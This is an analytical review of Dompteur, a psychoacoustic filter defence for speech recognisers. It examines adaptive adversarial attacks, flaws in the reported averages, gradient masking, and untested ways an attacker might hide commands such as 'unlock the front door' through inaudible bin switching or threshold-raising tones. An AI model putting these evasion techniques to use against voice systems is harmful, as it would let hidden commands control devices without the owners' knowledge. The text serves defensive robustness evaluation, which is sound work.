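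MP3 compression is an unreliable cleaning step for more recent recognisers. When the attacker didn't know about it, strong compression lowered the WER of the small Whisper model tested by Prescott and colleagues from 38.46% to 19.59%, but raised that of wav2vec 2.0, another neural recogniser, from 10.06% to 17.51%. Prescott and colleagues then adapted the attack to the compression, using the same kind of approximation as Carlini and Wagner, and raised the cap on the noise tenfold. Whisper's WER was 104.69% with MP3, compared with 82.09% under an attack of the same size without it.

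None of these tests would count against Dompteur in the same way, because it isn't meant to guarantee the correct transcript. Eisenhofer and colleagues want to confine the attacker to sounds that people also use. They write that "an attack cannot be hidden in inaudible ranges", but the formula for the mask supports a narrower claim.

### What gets through the filter

To guarantee audible attacks, the filter would have to stop every perturbation that is too quiet to hear. But it has no original recording for comparison and receives only the speech and perturbation already mixed, so the mask tests their combined level in each bin.

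The hiding attack of Schönherr and colleagues, by contrast, has the original and compares only the perturbation with the thresholds. The two tests are easy to confuse because both use the symbol H:

- The filter deletes a bin if the level of speech and perturbation together is at most H + Φ.
- A listener misses the perturbation if the level of the perturbation alone is at most H.

In a frequency bin with loud speech, the perturbation can be too quiet for a listener to hear, while the speech and perturbation together are far too loud for the filter to delete.

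For instance, the 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz from the earlier worked example raised the threshold in its own bin to 51.6 dB. If an attacker adds a 35 dB perturbation to that bin, it is almost 17 dB too quiet to hear, according to the hearing model. But with a margin of 0, the filter passes the bin with the perturbation inside, because the bin's total level is about 60 dB, well over the threshold.

The perturbation changes the bin's level by at most about half a decibel. It is 25 dB below the tone, so its amplitude is 10^(−25/20), or 5.6%, of the tone's. The level rises by 20 log₁₀(1.056) = 0.48 dB if the two waves are in phase and falls by 0.50 dB if they are in opposite phase. Other phases produce changes between these two values.

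This is an inference from the formula and required no experiment. The hearing model may overestimate how well a pure tone hides noise, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since a perturbation of 30 dB would still change the bin by almost 0.3 dB.

The speech and the perturbation can each be above or below its required level, which gives four cases. The table assumes a margin of 0 and omits bins very close to the threshold.

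| Speech in the bin | Perturbation in the bin | Filter's action | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Deletes the bin | None |
| Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Keeps the bin | Audible perturbation |
| Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Keeps the bin | Audible perturbation |
| Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Keeps the bin | Inaudible perturbation |

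The filter completely closes the first route, so an attacker can no longer hide sound in the quiet frequencies next to a loud one, where there is plenty of room. The last row shows the gap in the guarantee. An attacker can still make inaudible changes to audible bins, even though bins in which nothing can be heard are now useless to them.

Other filters of this type have the same gap. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) uses the masking formula from the worked example. It adds the energy of the two neighbouring bins to each bin's level, then sets the bin to zero if the total is below the threshold. This method also tests speech and perturbation together.

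### How the margin limits hidden changes

The filter keeps a bin only if its total level exceeds the threshold by more than a margin of Φ decibels, and an inaudible perturbation is at or below the threshold. An inaudible perturbation in a surviving bin must therefore be more than Φ decibels weaker than the total, so raising the margin further limits how strong it can be relative to that total.

This limits how much the perturbation can have changed the bin's level. Let r = 10^(−Φ/20). The perturbation's amplitude is less than r times the total amplitude, so the amplitude of the speech alone is between 1 − r and 1 + r times the total. The perturbation can therefore have raised the level by at most −20 log₁₀(1 − r) decibels or lowered it by at most 20 log₁₀(1 + r) decibels.

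| Margin Φ | r | Largest hidden rise | Largest hidden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | no fixed limit | 6.0 dB |
| 6 dB | 0.50 | 6.0 dB | 3.5 dB |
| 12 dB | 0.25 | 2.5 dB | 1.9 dB |
| 14 dB | 0.20 | 1.9 dB | 1.6 dB |

These limits are also inferred from the formula, and they assume that the hearing model is right and that the perturbation leaves the thresholds nearly unchanged. They suggest that higher margins will make hidden attacks harder, because an attacker who wants to change a surviving bin by more than the limit has to use an audible perturbation. Some hidden change is still possible at any margin that leaves some speech to recognise. For example, the first bin of the three-bin frame has a level of 62 dB and a threshold of 40 dB, so a 35 dB perturbation there is inaudible and passes the filter even at a margin of 12 dB.

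How much room is left depends on how the thresholds are computed. With the formula from the worked example, the 60 dB tone is only 8.4 dB above its threshold, so a 12 dB margin would delete the tone. Dompteur still recognises speech at that margin, so its thresholds must be lower relative to the strongest parts of speech. A 12 dB margin is therefore not equivalent across implementations.

The limits also apply only to bins that the filter would keep both with and without the perturbation. Near the cut-off, a much smaller change can have a large effect. For example, the second bin of the frame has a level of 45 dB and a threshold of 38 dB. With a margin of 6 dB, the cut-off is 44 dB, so the filter keeps the bin. A perturbation of 26 dB in opposite phase lowers the level by just over 1 dB, to slightly less than 44 dB, and the filter then removes the bin. The listener still hears practically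 the original sound, since the perturbation is 12 dB below the threshold, but the network no longer receives the bin. In the same way, an attacker could raise a bin that is just below the cut-off and make it appear in the network's input.

Such an attacker would also have to track the thresholds, which change as the recording changes. The filter computes H from the sound it receives, including the perturbation, so a strong perturbation can raise the thresholds nearby and cause the filter to delete some of the speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues' attack program therefore recalculates the thresholds at intervals while it adjusts the recording.

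Changes of a decibel or two may or may not be enough for a successful attack. A recording of a few seconds contains tens of thousands of bins, and gradient descent can choose all the changes together. The hidden perturbations of Qin and colleagues were enough to control an unfiltered recogniser, but Dompteur would have deleted some of them, and an attacker limited to bins with loud speech has fewer places to make changes.

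In the only direct test of a hidden attack on Dompteur, Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the 2018 hiding attack without adapting it to the filters, and it produced no successful adversarial examples. They had expected this because the filter deletes the ranges the attack tries to use. That can only be part of the explanation, because the attack makes its largest changes where the hearing thresholds are highest, around the loudest sounds, and some of those bins survive the filter. The attack may also have failed because it calculated its steps for a recogniser without the filters.

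The formula thus doesn't rule out an inaudible attack, and neither does the failure of an attack that ignored the filters. Whether one can succeed depends on how the retrained network responds to many small changes at once, which can't be determined from the mask. Supporting the claim that successful attacks on Dompteur are audible therefore requires experiments in which the attacker accounts for the filters and people listen to the results.

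## How much noise must an attacker add once the filter is known?

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this by extending the 2018 hiding attack to account for both of Dompteur's filters. In their introduction, they report an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, or about 270 times the energy. That figure is based on two successful attacks out of 50, at a setting that also removes audible sound. With the filter set to the hearing threshold, the attack succeeded on every recording and needed only 2.4 to 5.4 dB more noise than attacks on unmodified Kaldi.

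### How the attack takes the filters into account

The attacker first works out what Kaldi's neural network must output for each frame so that the decoder produces the chosen sentence. The attacker then uses gradient descent to change the recording until the network's output is close enough to that target. At every step, the attacker finds how each part of the recording affects the error by tracing the error back from the output to the waveform, which in Dompteur includes tracing it through the filters.

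The attack does not adjust anything that either filter deletes. It sets the gradient to zero outside the band from 200 to 7,000 Hz and multiplies it by the psychoacoustic filter's mask of ones and zeros. In the three-bin frame of the previous section, with a margin of 0, the attack would adjust the first two bins and ignore the third. A change to the third bin would reach the network only if it were large enough to lift the bin over the threshold, but the gradient calculation does not account for that.

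Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the attack on 50 recordings of about 5 seconds each from the *Wall Street Journal* test set. The target was always "send secret financial report", which requires about 4.8 speech sounds per second. They chose recordings and a target that made the attacker's task easy, so that a failure could be attributed to the defense. They tested seven margins between 0 and 14 dB, always together with the band-pass filter, and allowed the attack up to 2,000 steps.

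Eisenhofer and colleagues also repeated every attack with four learning rates (0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). The learning rate sets how far each step of gradient descent moves. Small steps generally add less noise but get stuck more often before the attack succeeds. For each recording, the researchers kept the successful attack with the least noise, to imitate an attacker who searches thoroughly.

For comparison, they attacked unmodified Kaldi twice, once ignoring the hearing thresholds and once using the 2018 hiding method. That method had no successes when run unchanged against Dompteur. The table shows results for the best examples. A lower SNRseg means more noise, and the averages include only successful attacks.

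| Target of the attack | Successes | Mean SNRseg | Least noisy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without hiding | 50/50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 37/50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50/50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50/50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46/50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27/50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2/50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
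| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2/50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0/50 | none | none |

An attacker who knows about the filters can still get the exact target sentence transcribed every time at margins of 0 and 3 dB. From 6 dB upwards, the perturbation in successful attacks is on average stronger than the speech. Attacks rarely succeed at 12 dB, the lowest margin that Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend against such an attacker.

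The zero in the last row does not rule out a successful attack. Even if the attack worked on 6% of such recordings, a sample of 50 would contain no successes about one time in twenty. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that other recordings might work, and an attacker can try far more than 50.

### Where the 24.33 dB comes from

The headline figure, 24.33 dB, is the difference between two averages in the table: 8.71 dB for the hiding attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB for the attack on Dompteur at a margin of 12. The second average covers two recordings, at −13.56 dB and −17.69 dB. The difference is 21.42 dB if the Kaldi attack without hiding is the baseline.

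Eisenhofer and colleagues call 24.33 dB an average in their introduction, which suggests that it describes a typical attack on Dompteur. Later in the paper, they write more accurately of a drop of "up to" 24.33 dB. They also say the perturbation has ten times more energy than the speech. This understates the result for these two recordings, since −15.62 dB corresponds to about 36 times.

Only two attacks succeeded at each of the margins 12 and 13, too few for a stable average. The successful attacks at 13 were on average almost 2 dB less noisy than those at 12, even though the filter is stricter at 13 and deletes more sound. This difference is probably due to chance in which recordings and learning rates produced the successes.

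The learning rate matters a great deal here. Both successes at a margin of 12 needed large steps, one at a rate of 0.5 and the other at 1. Large steps are noisy even when there is no defense at all:

| Learning rate | Kaldi, without hiding | Dompteur, Φ = 0 | Dompteur, Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.80 dB (50/50) | 6.03 dB (31/50) | none |
| 0.1 | 2.15 dB (50/50) | 3.74 dB (38/50) | none |
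| 0.5 | −8.54 dB (49/50) | −3.78 dB (48/50) | −13.56 dB (1/50) |
| 1 | −13.68 dB (50/50) | −7.44 dB (49/50) | −17.69 dB (1/50) |

On unmodified Kaldi, raising the learning rate from its lowest value to its highest added 19.5 dB of noise, nearly as much as the 21.42 dB attributed to Dompteur. At equal learning rates, the two successful attacks at a margin of 12 were only 4 to 5 dB noisier than the average attack on Kaldi. This comparison may understate the defense's effect, because the two recordings were probably easy to attack. Compared with the least noisy attacks on Kaldi at the same rates, the two attacks were about 13 dB noisier.

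The filter's share of the 21.42 dB depends on whether an attacker has to use large steps. If small steps can't succeed at a margin of 12, then attacking Dompteur does require the extra noise that large steps add. If an attacker could start with large steps and then remove the surplus noise with small ones, much of that noise would be avoidable. Qin and colleagues used a similar two-stage search for their hidden perturbations in 2019. The experiment on Dompteur used one fixed rate per run, so it can't show whether the extra noise is necessary.

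### Averages that leave out the failures

The averages have another problem in every row with fewer than 50 successes. When a stricter filter makes an attack fail on the most difficult recordings, those recordings drop out of the average. The remaining recordings are easier to attack and need less noise, so the average understates how much noise an attacker needs.

This effect is strong at a margin of 0. With the smallest steps, the attack succeeded on 31 of the 50 recordings with an average of 6.03 dB, slightly less noisy than the 5.80 dB average for all 50 on unmodified Kaldi. This doesn't mean the filter made attacks quieter, because the 6.03 dB average leaves out the 19 recordings on which the attack succeeded only with larger steps. The published average for all 50 is 3.36 dB, so those 19 must have averaged about −1 dB or lower, which suggests they were much harder to attack than the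 other 31.

The same effect can make a stricter filter seem weaker. At the smallest learning rate, the average was 1.21 dB over ten successes at a margin of 6, and 1.50 dB over only four successes at a margin of 9.

This bias affects the headline figure twice, in opposite directions. At a margin of 12, the figure leaves out the 48 failures, which would presumably have needed more noise than the two successes, so the reported increase in noise is too low. But the hiding attack on Kaldi also failed on 13 recordings, so its baseline of 8.71 dB understates the noise that attack needs, which makes the reported increase too high. The two errors may not cancel out.

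Only three rows of the main table avoid the problem, because they cover all 50 recordings: Kaldi without hiding, and Dompteur at margins of 0 and 3. Compared with the Kaldi row, the filter forces the attacker to add 2.4 dB more noise at a margin of 0 and 5.0 dB more at 3. The figure for a margin of 6, 10.5 dB, is nearly as reliable, with four recordings missing.

Averaging over only the successful attacks is fine as long as readers can see how many succeeded. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, calls this measure a "conditional average distortion" and reports it beside the probability of success. Eisenhofer and colleagues give both numbers in their full results, but their introduction gives the average without the success rate.

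A median would be less misleading than an average. If each failed attack is counted as noisier than any success, the median is meaningful as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses medians to compare some image attacks and omits the curve where fewer than half succeeded. Under that rule, Dompteur would have no median for margins of 12 or more. At a margin of 9, with 27 successes, the median would lie between the second- and third-noisiest successes, well below the reported average of −7.14 dB unless the successes were all about equally noisy.

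An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually, so Carlini and colleagues recommend in their evaluation guidelines that researchers report how much distortion it needs. Its success rate is informative only if researchers state a limit and count anything noisier as a failure. One possible limit for Dompteur is an SNRseg of 0 dB, where speech and perturbation are equally strong on average. The two successes at a margin of 12 and the two at 13 would then count as failures, while some of those at 9 would still count as successes.

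But any single limit is arbitrary. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack on image classifiers can do well at one limit and poorly at another, so they prefer a curve that shows performance across all perturbation sizes. For Dompteur, such a curve would show, for each margin, what share of the 50 recordings an attacker could use at a given noise level. Drawing it would require only the individual results behind the averages, not new attacks.

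The column for the least noisy success gives one point on that curve, and leaving out failed attacks doesn't distort it. It is also the most relevant figure for attackers who can choose their recording. Compared with Kaldi without hiding, the least noisy success is 3.8 dB noisier at a margin of 0, 8.9 dB at 6 and 11.2 dB at 9. The difference jumps to 28 dB at 12, where only large steps worked. At a margin of 9, an attacker free to choose among the 50 recordings could still find one in which the speech had about twice the energy of the perturbation.

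### Deleting audible sound does most of the work

A margin of 0 tests the idea behind Dompteur most directly, because the psychoacoustic filter then removes only inaudible sound. If attacks on ordinary recognisers depended mainly on inaudible sound, removing it should have made them much noisier. The noise was 2.4 dB higher than in the attack on Kaldi without hiding, or about 1.8 times the energy. It was 5.4 dB higher than in the hiding attack, or about 3.4 times the energy, though that baseline covers only 37 recordings.

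Even this small increase seems to come from the step size, or learning rate. Dompteur comes out noisier overall because the smallest steps worked on all 50 recordings for Kaldi but on only 31 for Dompteur. At each of the four learning rates, the average attack on Dompteur at a margin of 0 was less noisy than the average attack on Kaldi without hiding. For the smaller rates, this may be because the averages leave out failed attacks. That can't explain the two larger rates, where nearly all attacks succeeded on both systems and Dompteur's were still 4.8 and 6.2 dB less noisy, possibly because the adaptive attack wastes no noise on bins that the filter deletes, while large steps against Kaldi put noise everywhere. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that attacks on their system were more distorted than the baselines in all configurations, which is true of the best examples but not of these averages.

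Raising the margin has a much larger effect. Increasing it from 0 to 6 dB lowered the average by another 8.1 dB, and almost all the attacks still succeeded. This roughly matches the formula for the mask. In a bin where the original recording is quiet, the attacker's sound reaches the network only if it exceeds the threshold plus the margin, so each extra decibel of margin requires about one more decibel of noise there. The filter keeps bins where the speech is loud regardless of what the attacker adds, but a higher margin leaves fewer of them.

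At these margins, the filter also deletes sound that people can hear. Of the headline 24.33 dB, 5.35 dB was already present at the hearing threshold, and raising the margin added the other 18.98 dB. The results therefore support a slightly different account from the abstract's. Dompteur makes attacks much noisier mainly by making the recogniser less sensitive than a human ear, so that it responds only to sounds well above the hearing threshold. Aligning the recogniser with human hearing, the aim Eisenhofer and colleagues describe, accounts for less of the effect.

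The energy of the perturbation is only a rough guide to how audible it is. At a margin of 0, an attacker may have to move noise from bins where speech masks it to bins where nothing masks it. The SNRseg would barely change, but listeners might notice the noise much more.

### Birdsong and music

An attacker can also start from recordings of birds or music, either of which could be an excuse for playing odd sounds. Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 of each. The next table shows how much noise the attack on Dompteur added compared with the attack on Kaldi without hiding.

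| Margin | Speech | Birdsong | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 2.4 dB more (50/50) | 2.3 dB more (50/50) | 3.1 dB less (50/50) |
| 6 dB | 10.5 dB more (46/50) | 14.0 dB more (31/50) | 7.2 dB more (45/50) |
| 12 dB | 21.4 dB more (2/50) | 24.1 dB more (5/50) | 21.3 dB more (3/50) |

The pattern is similar in all three experiments. Deleting only inaudible sound changes little, a margin of 6 makes a clear difference, and at 12 the attack mostly fails. The results at 12 still rest on few successes, ten out of 150 in total, but their agreement makes it less likely that the figure for speech was a fluke of two recordings. The doubt about step size remains, because all three experiments used the same attack with the same learning rates.

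The 24.1 dB for birdsong and the 24.33 dB for speech aren't directly comparable because they have different baselines. With the baseline used for birdsong, the figure for speech is 21.4 dB. Relative to the hiding attack, the increase for birdsong would be 30 dB, but that baseline means little here because the hiding attack on Kaldi succeeded on only five of the bird recordings and three of the music recordings.

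The least favorable result for the defense came from music at a margin of 0, where removing inaudible sound did not by itself make the attack noisier. The filtered system was easier to attack than unmodified Kaldi by both measures: the attack succeeded on 50 recordings instead of 45, and the average SNRseg was 26.35 dB instead of 23.26 dB. The averages leave out failed attacks, but that can't explain the difference in noise, because it would make Kaldi's average look less noisy. Perhaps the filter removes some of the music and leaves the attacker with less competing sound to overcome, though the experiment didn't test this.

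At a margin of 12, the average SNRseg for music was 1.94 dB, so the music was still slightly stronger than the perturbation, while the values for speech and bird recordings were far below zero. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that the loudness of music varies more, which raises the SNRseg in general, and that the absolute amount of added noise was similar for all three. The higher value therefore doesn't mean that music hides the noise better. SNRseg is useful for comparing two attacks on the same kind of recording, but not for comparing different kinds, such as music and speech.

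### Longer and shorter commands

The amount of noise also depends on how much text the attacker wants to fit into a recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested targets of 1 to 20 speech sounds per second, running 20 attacks of up to 1,000 steps at each rate. The noise increased with the rate up to about 12 sounds per second, then levelled off. An attacker who fits in more speech sounds has to change more of the original ones and has less time for each.

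Attackers can exploit this by choosing a shorter command or a longer recording. "Unlock the front door" has about 15 speech sounds, compared with 24 in "send secret financial report", so it would need only about 3 per second in a 5-second recording. Spreading either command over a longer recording would lower the rate further. Eisenhofer and colleagues concluded that 4.8 sounds per second was a reasonable choice for their main experiment, but they varied the rate only at a margin of 0, where attacks succeed anyway. They didn't test whether a shorter command would succeed more often than 2 times in 50 at a margin of 12, which matters more to anyone relying on that setting.

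### The band-pass filter on its own

All the attacks on Dompteur so far had to pass both filters. To see what the band-pass filter contributes, Eisenhofer and colleagues switched the psychoacoustic filter off and attacked six recognisers, each trained on a different frequency band. They used 20 speech recordings for each recogniser and ran the attacks for up to 1,000 steps.

| Lower cut-off | Up to 7,000 Hz | Up to 5,000 Hz | Up to 3,000 Hz |
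|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 7.82 dB (18/20) | 7.55 dB (18/20) | 7.27 dB (11/20) |
| 500 Hz | 8.45 dB (20/20) | 7.90 dB (17/20) | 7.39 dB (12/20) |

Lowering the upper limit from 7,000 to 3,000 Hz removed about 60% of the band but increased the noise by only 0.6 dB in the first row and 1.1 dB in the second. Successes fell more noticeably, from 18 to 11 and from 20 to 12. Since the averages again omit the failures, the real increase in noise may be somewhat larger. Raising the lower limit from 300 to 500 Hz seems to have made attacks slightly quieter, but with only 20 recordings, a difference this small could easily be chance.

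Eisenhofer and colleagues expected this result, because an attacker who knows the band puts the perturbation inside it. *AudioFool* (2023), which describes another attack on speech recognition, likewise notes that an attacker can restrict the search to the frequencies that a known band-pass filter lets through. This restriction may not weaken the attack, since some attacks in the *AudioFool* experiments were more potent overall under tighter constraints.

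Speech is also strongest, and masks other sounds best, in the frequencies that remain. A narrower band can therefore make some attacks fail but gives the attacker little reason to make the successful ones louder. Dompteur used the same 200 to 7,000 Hz band at every margin, so the growing noise in the main experiment must come from the psychoacoustic filter and the networks trained with it.

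## Was the test attack strong enough?

A successful attack proves that an attacker can succeed with that amount of noise, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have worked. The noise figures for Dompteur are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs, and the success counts are lower limits on how often an attack can succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way around a defense, while a defender has to show that none exists.

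The adaptive attack succeeded on all 50 speech recordings at a margin of 3 dB and on none at 14 dB. The stricter filter may remove too much of the audio for any attack to succeed, or it may obstruct gradient descent, the search method behind the attack, without removing the solutions that a better search would find.

### Why the mask hampers gradient descent

The adaptive attack that Eisenhofer and colleagues designed multiplies the gradient by the filter's mask, so the gradient is zero in every bin below the cut-off, H + Φ:

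gradient for S(n, k) = gradient for T(n, k) × M(n, k)

If the thresholds stay fixed, this derivative is correct everywhere except exactly at the cut-off, where the filter's output jumps and has no derivative. But it describes only tiny changes, and larger ones can have a completely different effect.

The second bin of the earlier three-bin frame has a level of 45 dB and a threshold of 38 dB. With a margin of 12 dB, the cut-off is 50 dB, so the filter deletes the bin. Raising the level to 46 or 49 dB doesn't change the network's input, but just above 50 dB the whole bin appears. The attacker might need that bin to produce a particular speech sound. However, the gradient at 45 dB is zero, so the attacker can't tell from it that raising the level further would help.

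A bin's gradient also becomes zero if a step of gradient descent pushes the bin below the cut-off, so the attacker gets no signal to restore it.

A higher margin puts more bins in this position, which makes the attacker's task harder because the network responds to fewer sounds and the gradient covers less of the recording. The success counts can't show how much each effect contributes.

### Why larger steps may have worked better

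The results for different learning rates fit this explanation. At a margin of 9, the attack succeeded on 4 of 50 recordings with the smallest learning rate and on 23 with the largest. Against unmodified Kaldi and without hiding, the attack succeeded on at least 49 at every learning rate, so a small learning rate can work on these recordings.

Large steps could help even though the gradient in a deleted bin is zero. The attacker changes a waveform, and the frames of a spectrogram overlap, so a change meant for one bin also affects its neighbours. A large step may accidentally add enough energy to a deleted bin to lift it over the cut-off. The bin then has a gradient, so the attacker can adjust it deliberately. This is an inference from how the filter works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

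A simpler possible explanation is that a stricter filter requires a louder perturbation, which small steps may not reach in 2,000 rounds. Small steps also get stuck more often in local optima, where every small change makes the result worse. One could test whether the mask is responsible by repeating the attack at the smallest learning rate with a gradient that doesn't vanish below the cut-off. A large rise in the success rate would suggest that it is.

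### Gradient masking and its remedies

Gradient masking occurs when a defense leaves attackers without useful gradients. It can make a system look robust when adversarial examples have only become harder to find. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers that had been accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

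Athalye and colleagues' main remedy for operations with jumps or missing derivatives is to run the real defense to get the output, but substitute a smoother function when calculating the gradient. When they used the smoother function for both the output and the gradient, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether.

One of the seven defenses had a hard threshold much like Dompteur's. The defense encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros that showed which of several levels the brightness exceeded. Its designers' attack reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp in the gradient calculation, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0% with the same limit on the perturbation.

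The crudest substitute is to pretend the defense does nothing, which researchers call a straight-through approximation. Carlini and Wagner used it in 2018 for their attack through MP3 compression, which needed about 15 dB more distortion. For Dompteur, an attacker would set the mask to 1 when calculating the gradient but still apply the real mask to the recording.

The approximation works best when a defense changes its input very little. Dompteur probably doesn't meet that condition at high margins, where its filter deletes audible sound. Kaldi also replaces each empty bin with a fixed low number, which has no gradient either, so the attacker would need to bypass that step as well.

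Prescott and colleagues show how misleading a straight-through attack can be. They placed neural codecs in front of speech recognisers. A neural codec is a network that compresses sound by replacing pieces of its internal representation of the sound with the nearest entries from learned lists. A tiny change to the sound usually doesn't change which entries are chosen, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is in Dompteur's deleted bins.

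With the straight-through approximation, the attack left Whisper with a word error rate of only about 7% for each of three codecs, compared with 5.25% on clean speech without a codec. An earlier attack that ignored the codecs, with a noise limit one-fifth as high, had produced error rates of 9% to 11%. An attacker who accounts for the codecs and can add more noise should do at least as well, so the low error rate suggested a poor search rather than a strong defense.

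Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted mixture in the gradient calculation. They gave nearer entries more weight and gradually shifted the weight toward the nearest one, until the mixture resembled the real choice. This attack raised the error rate substantially, especially for codecs set to compress more strongly. But it was untargeted, and forcing an exact sentence through a codec may be much harder than causing errors.

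A similar approximation for Dompteur could replace the mask with a smooth curve:

M̃ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − H − Φ) / τ))

Here S is the bin's level in decibels, and τ sets how gradual the transition is. With τ = 2 dB, the bin at 45 dB has a value of 0.08 instead of 0, and raising it to 46 dB increases the value to 0.12. The attacker can now calculate whether raising the bin would help. Lowering τ during the attack brings the curve closer to the real mask.

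### Hard selection doesn't always block an attack

Discontinuities alone don't prove that Dompteur's results come from gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two image defenses that keep the largest values and discard the rest, and their experiences with the two were very different.

The first, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest outputs of each layer of a network to zero. Its designers wanted to make gradients useless to attackers, and ordinary gradient descent did work poorly against it. Tramèr and colleagues found that the error stayed almost constant over small changes to the image and then jumped. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version also trained on adversarial examples.

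The second defense is closer to Dompteur in design. It keeps only the strongest frequency components of an image, and its designers trained the classifier on images processed this way. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it without any special technique, by calculating gradients through the whole process. Their attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended classifier.

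Dompteur at low margins resembles the second case, since the attack succeeded on every recording with ordinary gradients. At high margins it may be more like the first. Shah and Raj also suggest that gradient masking may explain one result with their own masking filter.

Some defenses that process the input do seem to withstand careful attacks. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) built strong adaptive attacks that broke image compressors whose output looked unrealistic. Compressors that produced realistic, faithful images were much more resistant, and the researchers' analysis ruled out gradient masking as the reason. This result offers little direct support for Dompteur, whose filter leaves gaps in the spectrogram instead of reconstructing realistic speech.

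### Switching bins with inaudible sound

A better attack might succeed more often without becoming any quieter. An attacker has to add a sound of at least 42.8 dB to raise the 45 dB bin to its 50 dB cut-off, even if the two waves are perfectly in phase. That is almost 5 dB above the hearing threshold, so the change would be audible, which is what Dompteur is designed to achieve.

Bins closer to the cut-off are more of a concern, as the earlier example with a 6 dB margin showed. With the same 38 dB threshold and a 12 dB margin, an added sound of only 36.3 dB, inaudible under the hearing model, would raise a bin at 48 dB to the cut-off. An attacker using sounds no louder than the threshold could switch on any bin less than about 2.5 dB below the cut-off and switch off any bin less than about 1.9 dB above it.

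These calculations assume that the added sound doesn't change the thresholds. They also don't show how many bins lie in that narrow range, or whether switching them would be enough to produce a chosen sentence. But such switches are among the most promising ways to hide an attack on Dompteur, and the test attack could find them only by chance, because its gradient doesn't include the effect of crossing the cut-off.

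### Using the thresholds against the filter

An attacker could also leave a bin alone and move its cut-off, because a loud added sound raises the hearing thresholds around it.

The masking formula from the first worked example shows how this could make the filter delete real speech. Suppose the speech contains a 60 dB tone at 1,200 Hz. The tone's own masking puts the threshold in its bin at 51.3 dB. With a 6 dB margin, the cut-off is 57.3 dB, so the filter keeps the tone. If the attacker adds an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, the threshold at 1,200 Hz rises to 58.1 dB and the cut-off to 64.1 dB, so the filter deletes the speech tone. A listener could still just hear the speech tone, because the added tone alone would mask sounds at 1,200 Hz only up to 57.1 dB.

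This could be useful because an attacker has to suppress the original words as well as add new ones. A louder sound nearby is enough to mask a sound, whereas cancelling it requires a precisely timed opposing wave. The loud tone would normally reach the network too, where it might interfere with the attacker's sentence.

The band-pass filter may offer a way around that problem. The published description implies that Dompteur computes the thresholds before it removes frequencies outside the 200 to 7,000 Hz band. If so, a loud 150 Hz hum could raise the thresholds for speech just above 200 Hz, and the band-pass filter would then remove the hum. Masking weakens as the distance in frequency grows, so this would probably affect only the lowest part of the speech band.

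The test attack did not search for such effects. It ignored frequencies outside the band, and its formula has no term for how a change in one bin alters the threshold in another. The program released by Eisenhofer and colleagues appears to hold the thresholds fixed between periodic recalculations, so it corrects for threshold changes but is not designed to cause them.

Nobody seems to have tried this strategy on Dompteur. A listener would easily notice a tone 20 dB louder than the speech, so Dompteur would still have forced the attack to be audible. However, attacks using such a tone could succeed more often than the low success rates at high margins suggest, and an attacker might disguise the loud sound as music or a mechanical hum.

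### The case for the original test

Eisenhofer and colleagues did much of what critics of weak evaluations recommend. They gave the attacker full access and an easy task. For each recording, they kept the best result from four learning rates, which is similar to Athalye and colleagues' advice to report the best of several attacks on each input. They also kept the attack simple, citing Tramèr and colleagues, who recommend simple attacks and removing obstacles to the search.

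They report that the attack had converged, meaning its WER had stopped falling within 2,000 steps, so running it for longer probably wouldn't have changed much. But a search also stops improving when it gets stuck, so convergence doesn't show that no solution exists.

Solutions almost certainly existed for the recordings on which the attack failed. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the original speech with the spoken command. Even at a margin of 14, Dompteur recognises ordinary speech with a WER of 7.83%, so a clear recording of "send secret financial report" would probably work. Athalye and colleagues list an unlimited attack that doesn't always succeed as a warning sign that the attack needs improvement. By that standard, the result of 0 out of 50 at a margin of 14 reflects a limit of the search.

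A quiet solution may not exist, but an attacker could look for one by starting with a mixture in which the spoken command is loud enough to be recognised, then gradually reducing the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used a similar procedure against an undefended recogniser in 2018, lowering their limit on the noise after each success until they could find no further solution. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't describe such a stage in their attack.

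Attacks that use only the recogniser's outputs would provide another check, because a vanishing gradient doesn't hinder them. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect existing attacks of this kind to succeed against Dompteur, but with much more noise than their own attack. If one succeeded at a margin of 14, where the attack with full knowledge failed, that would be strong evidence of gradient masking.

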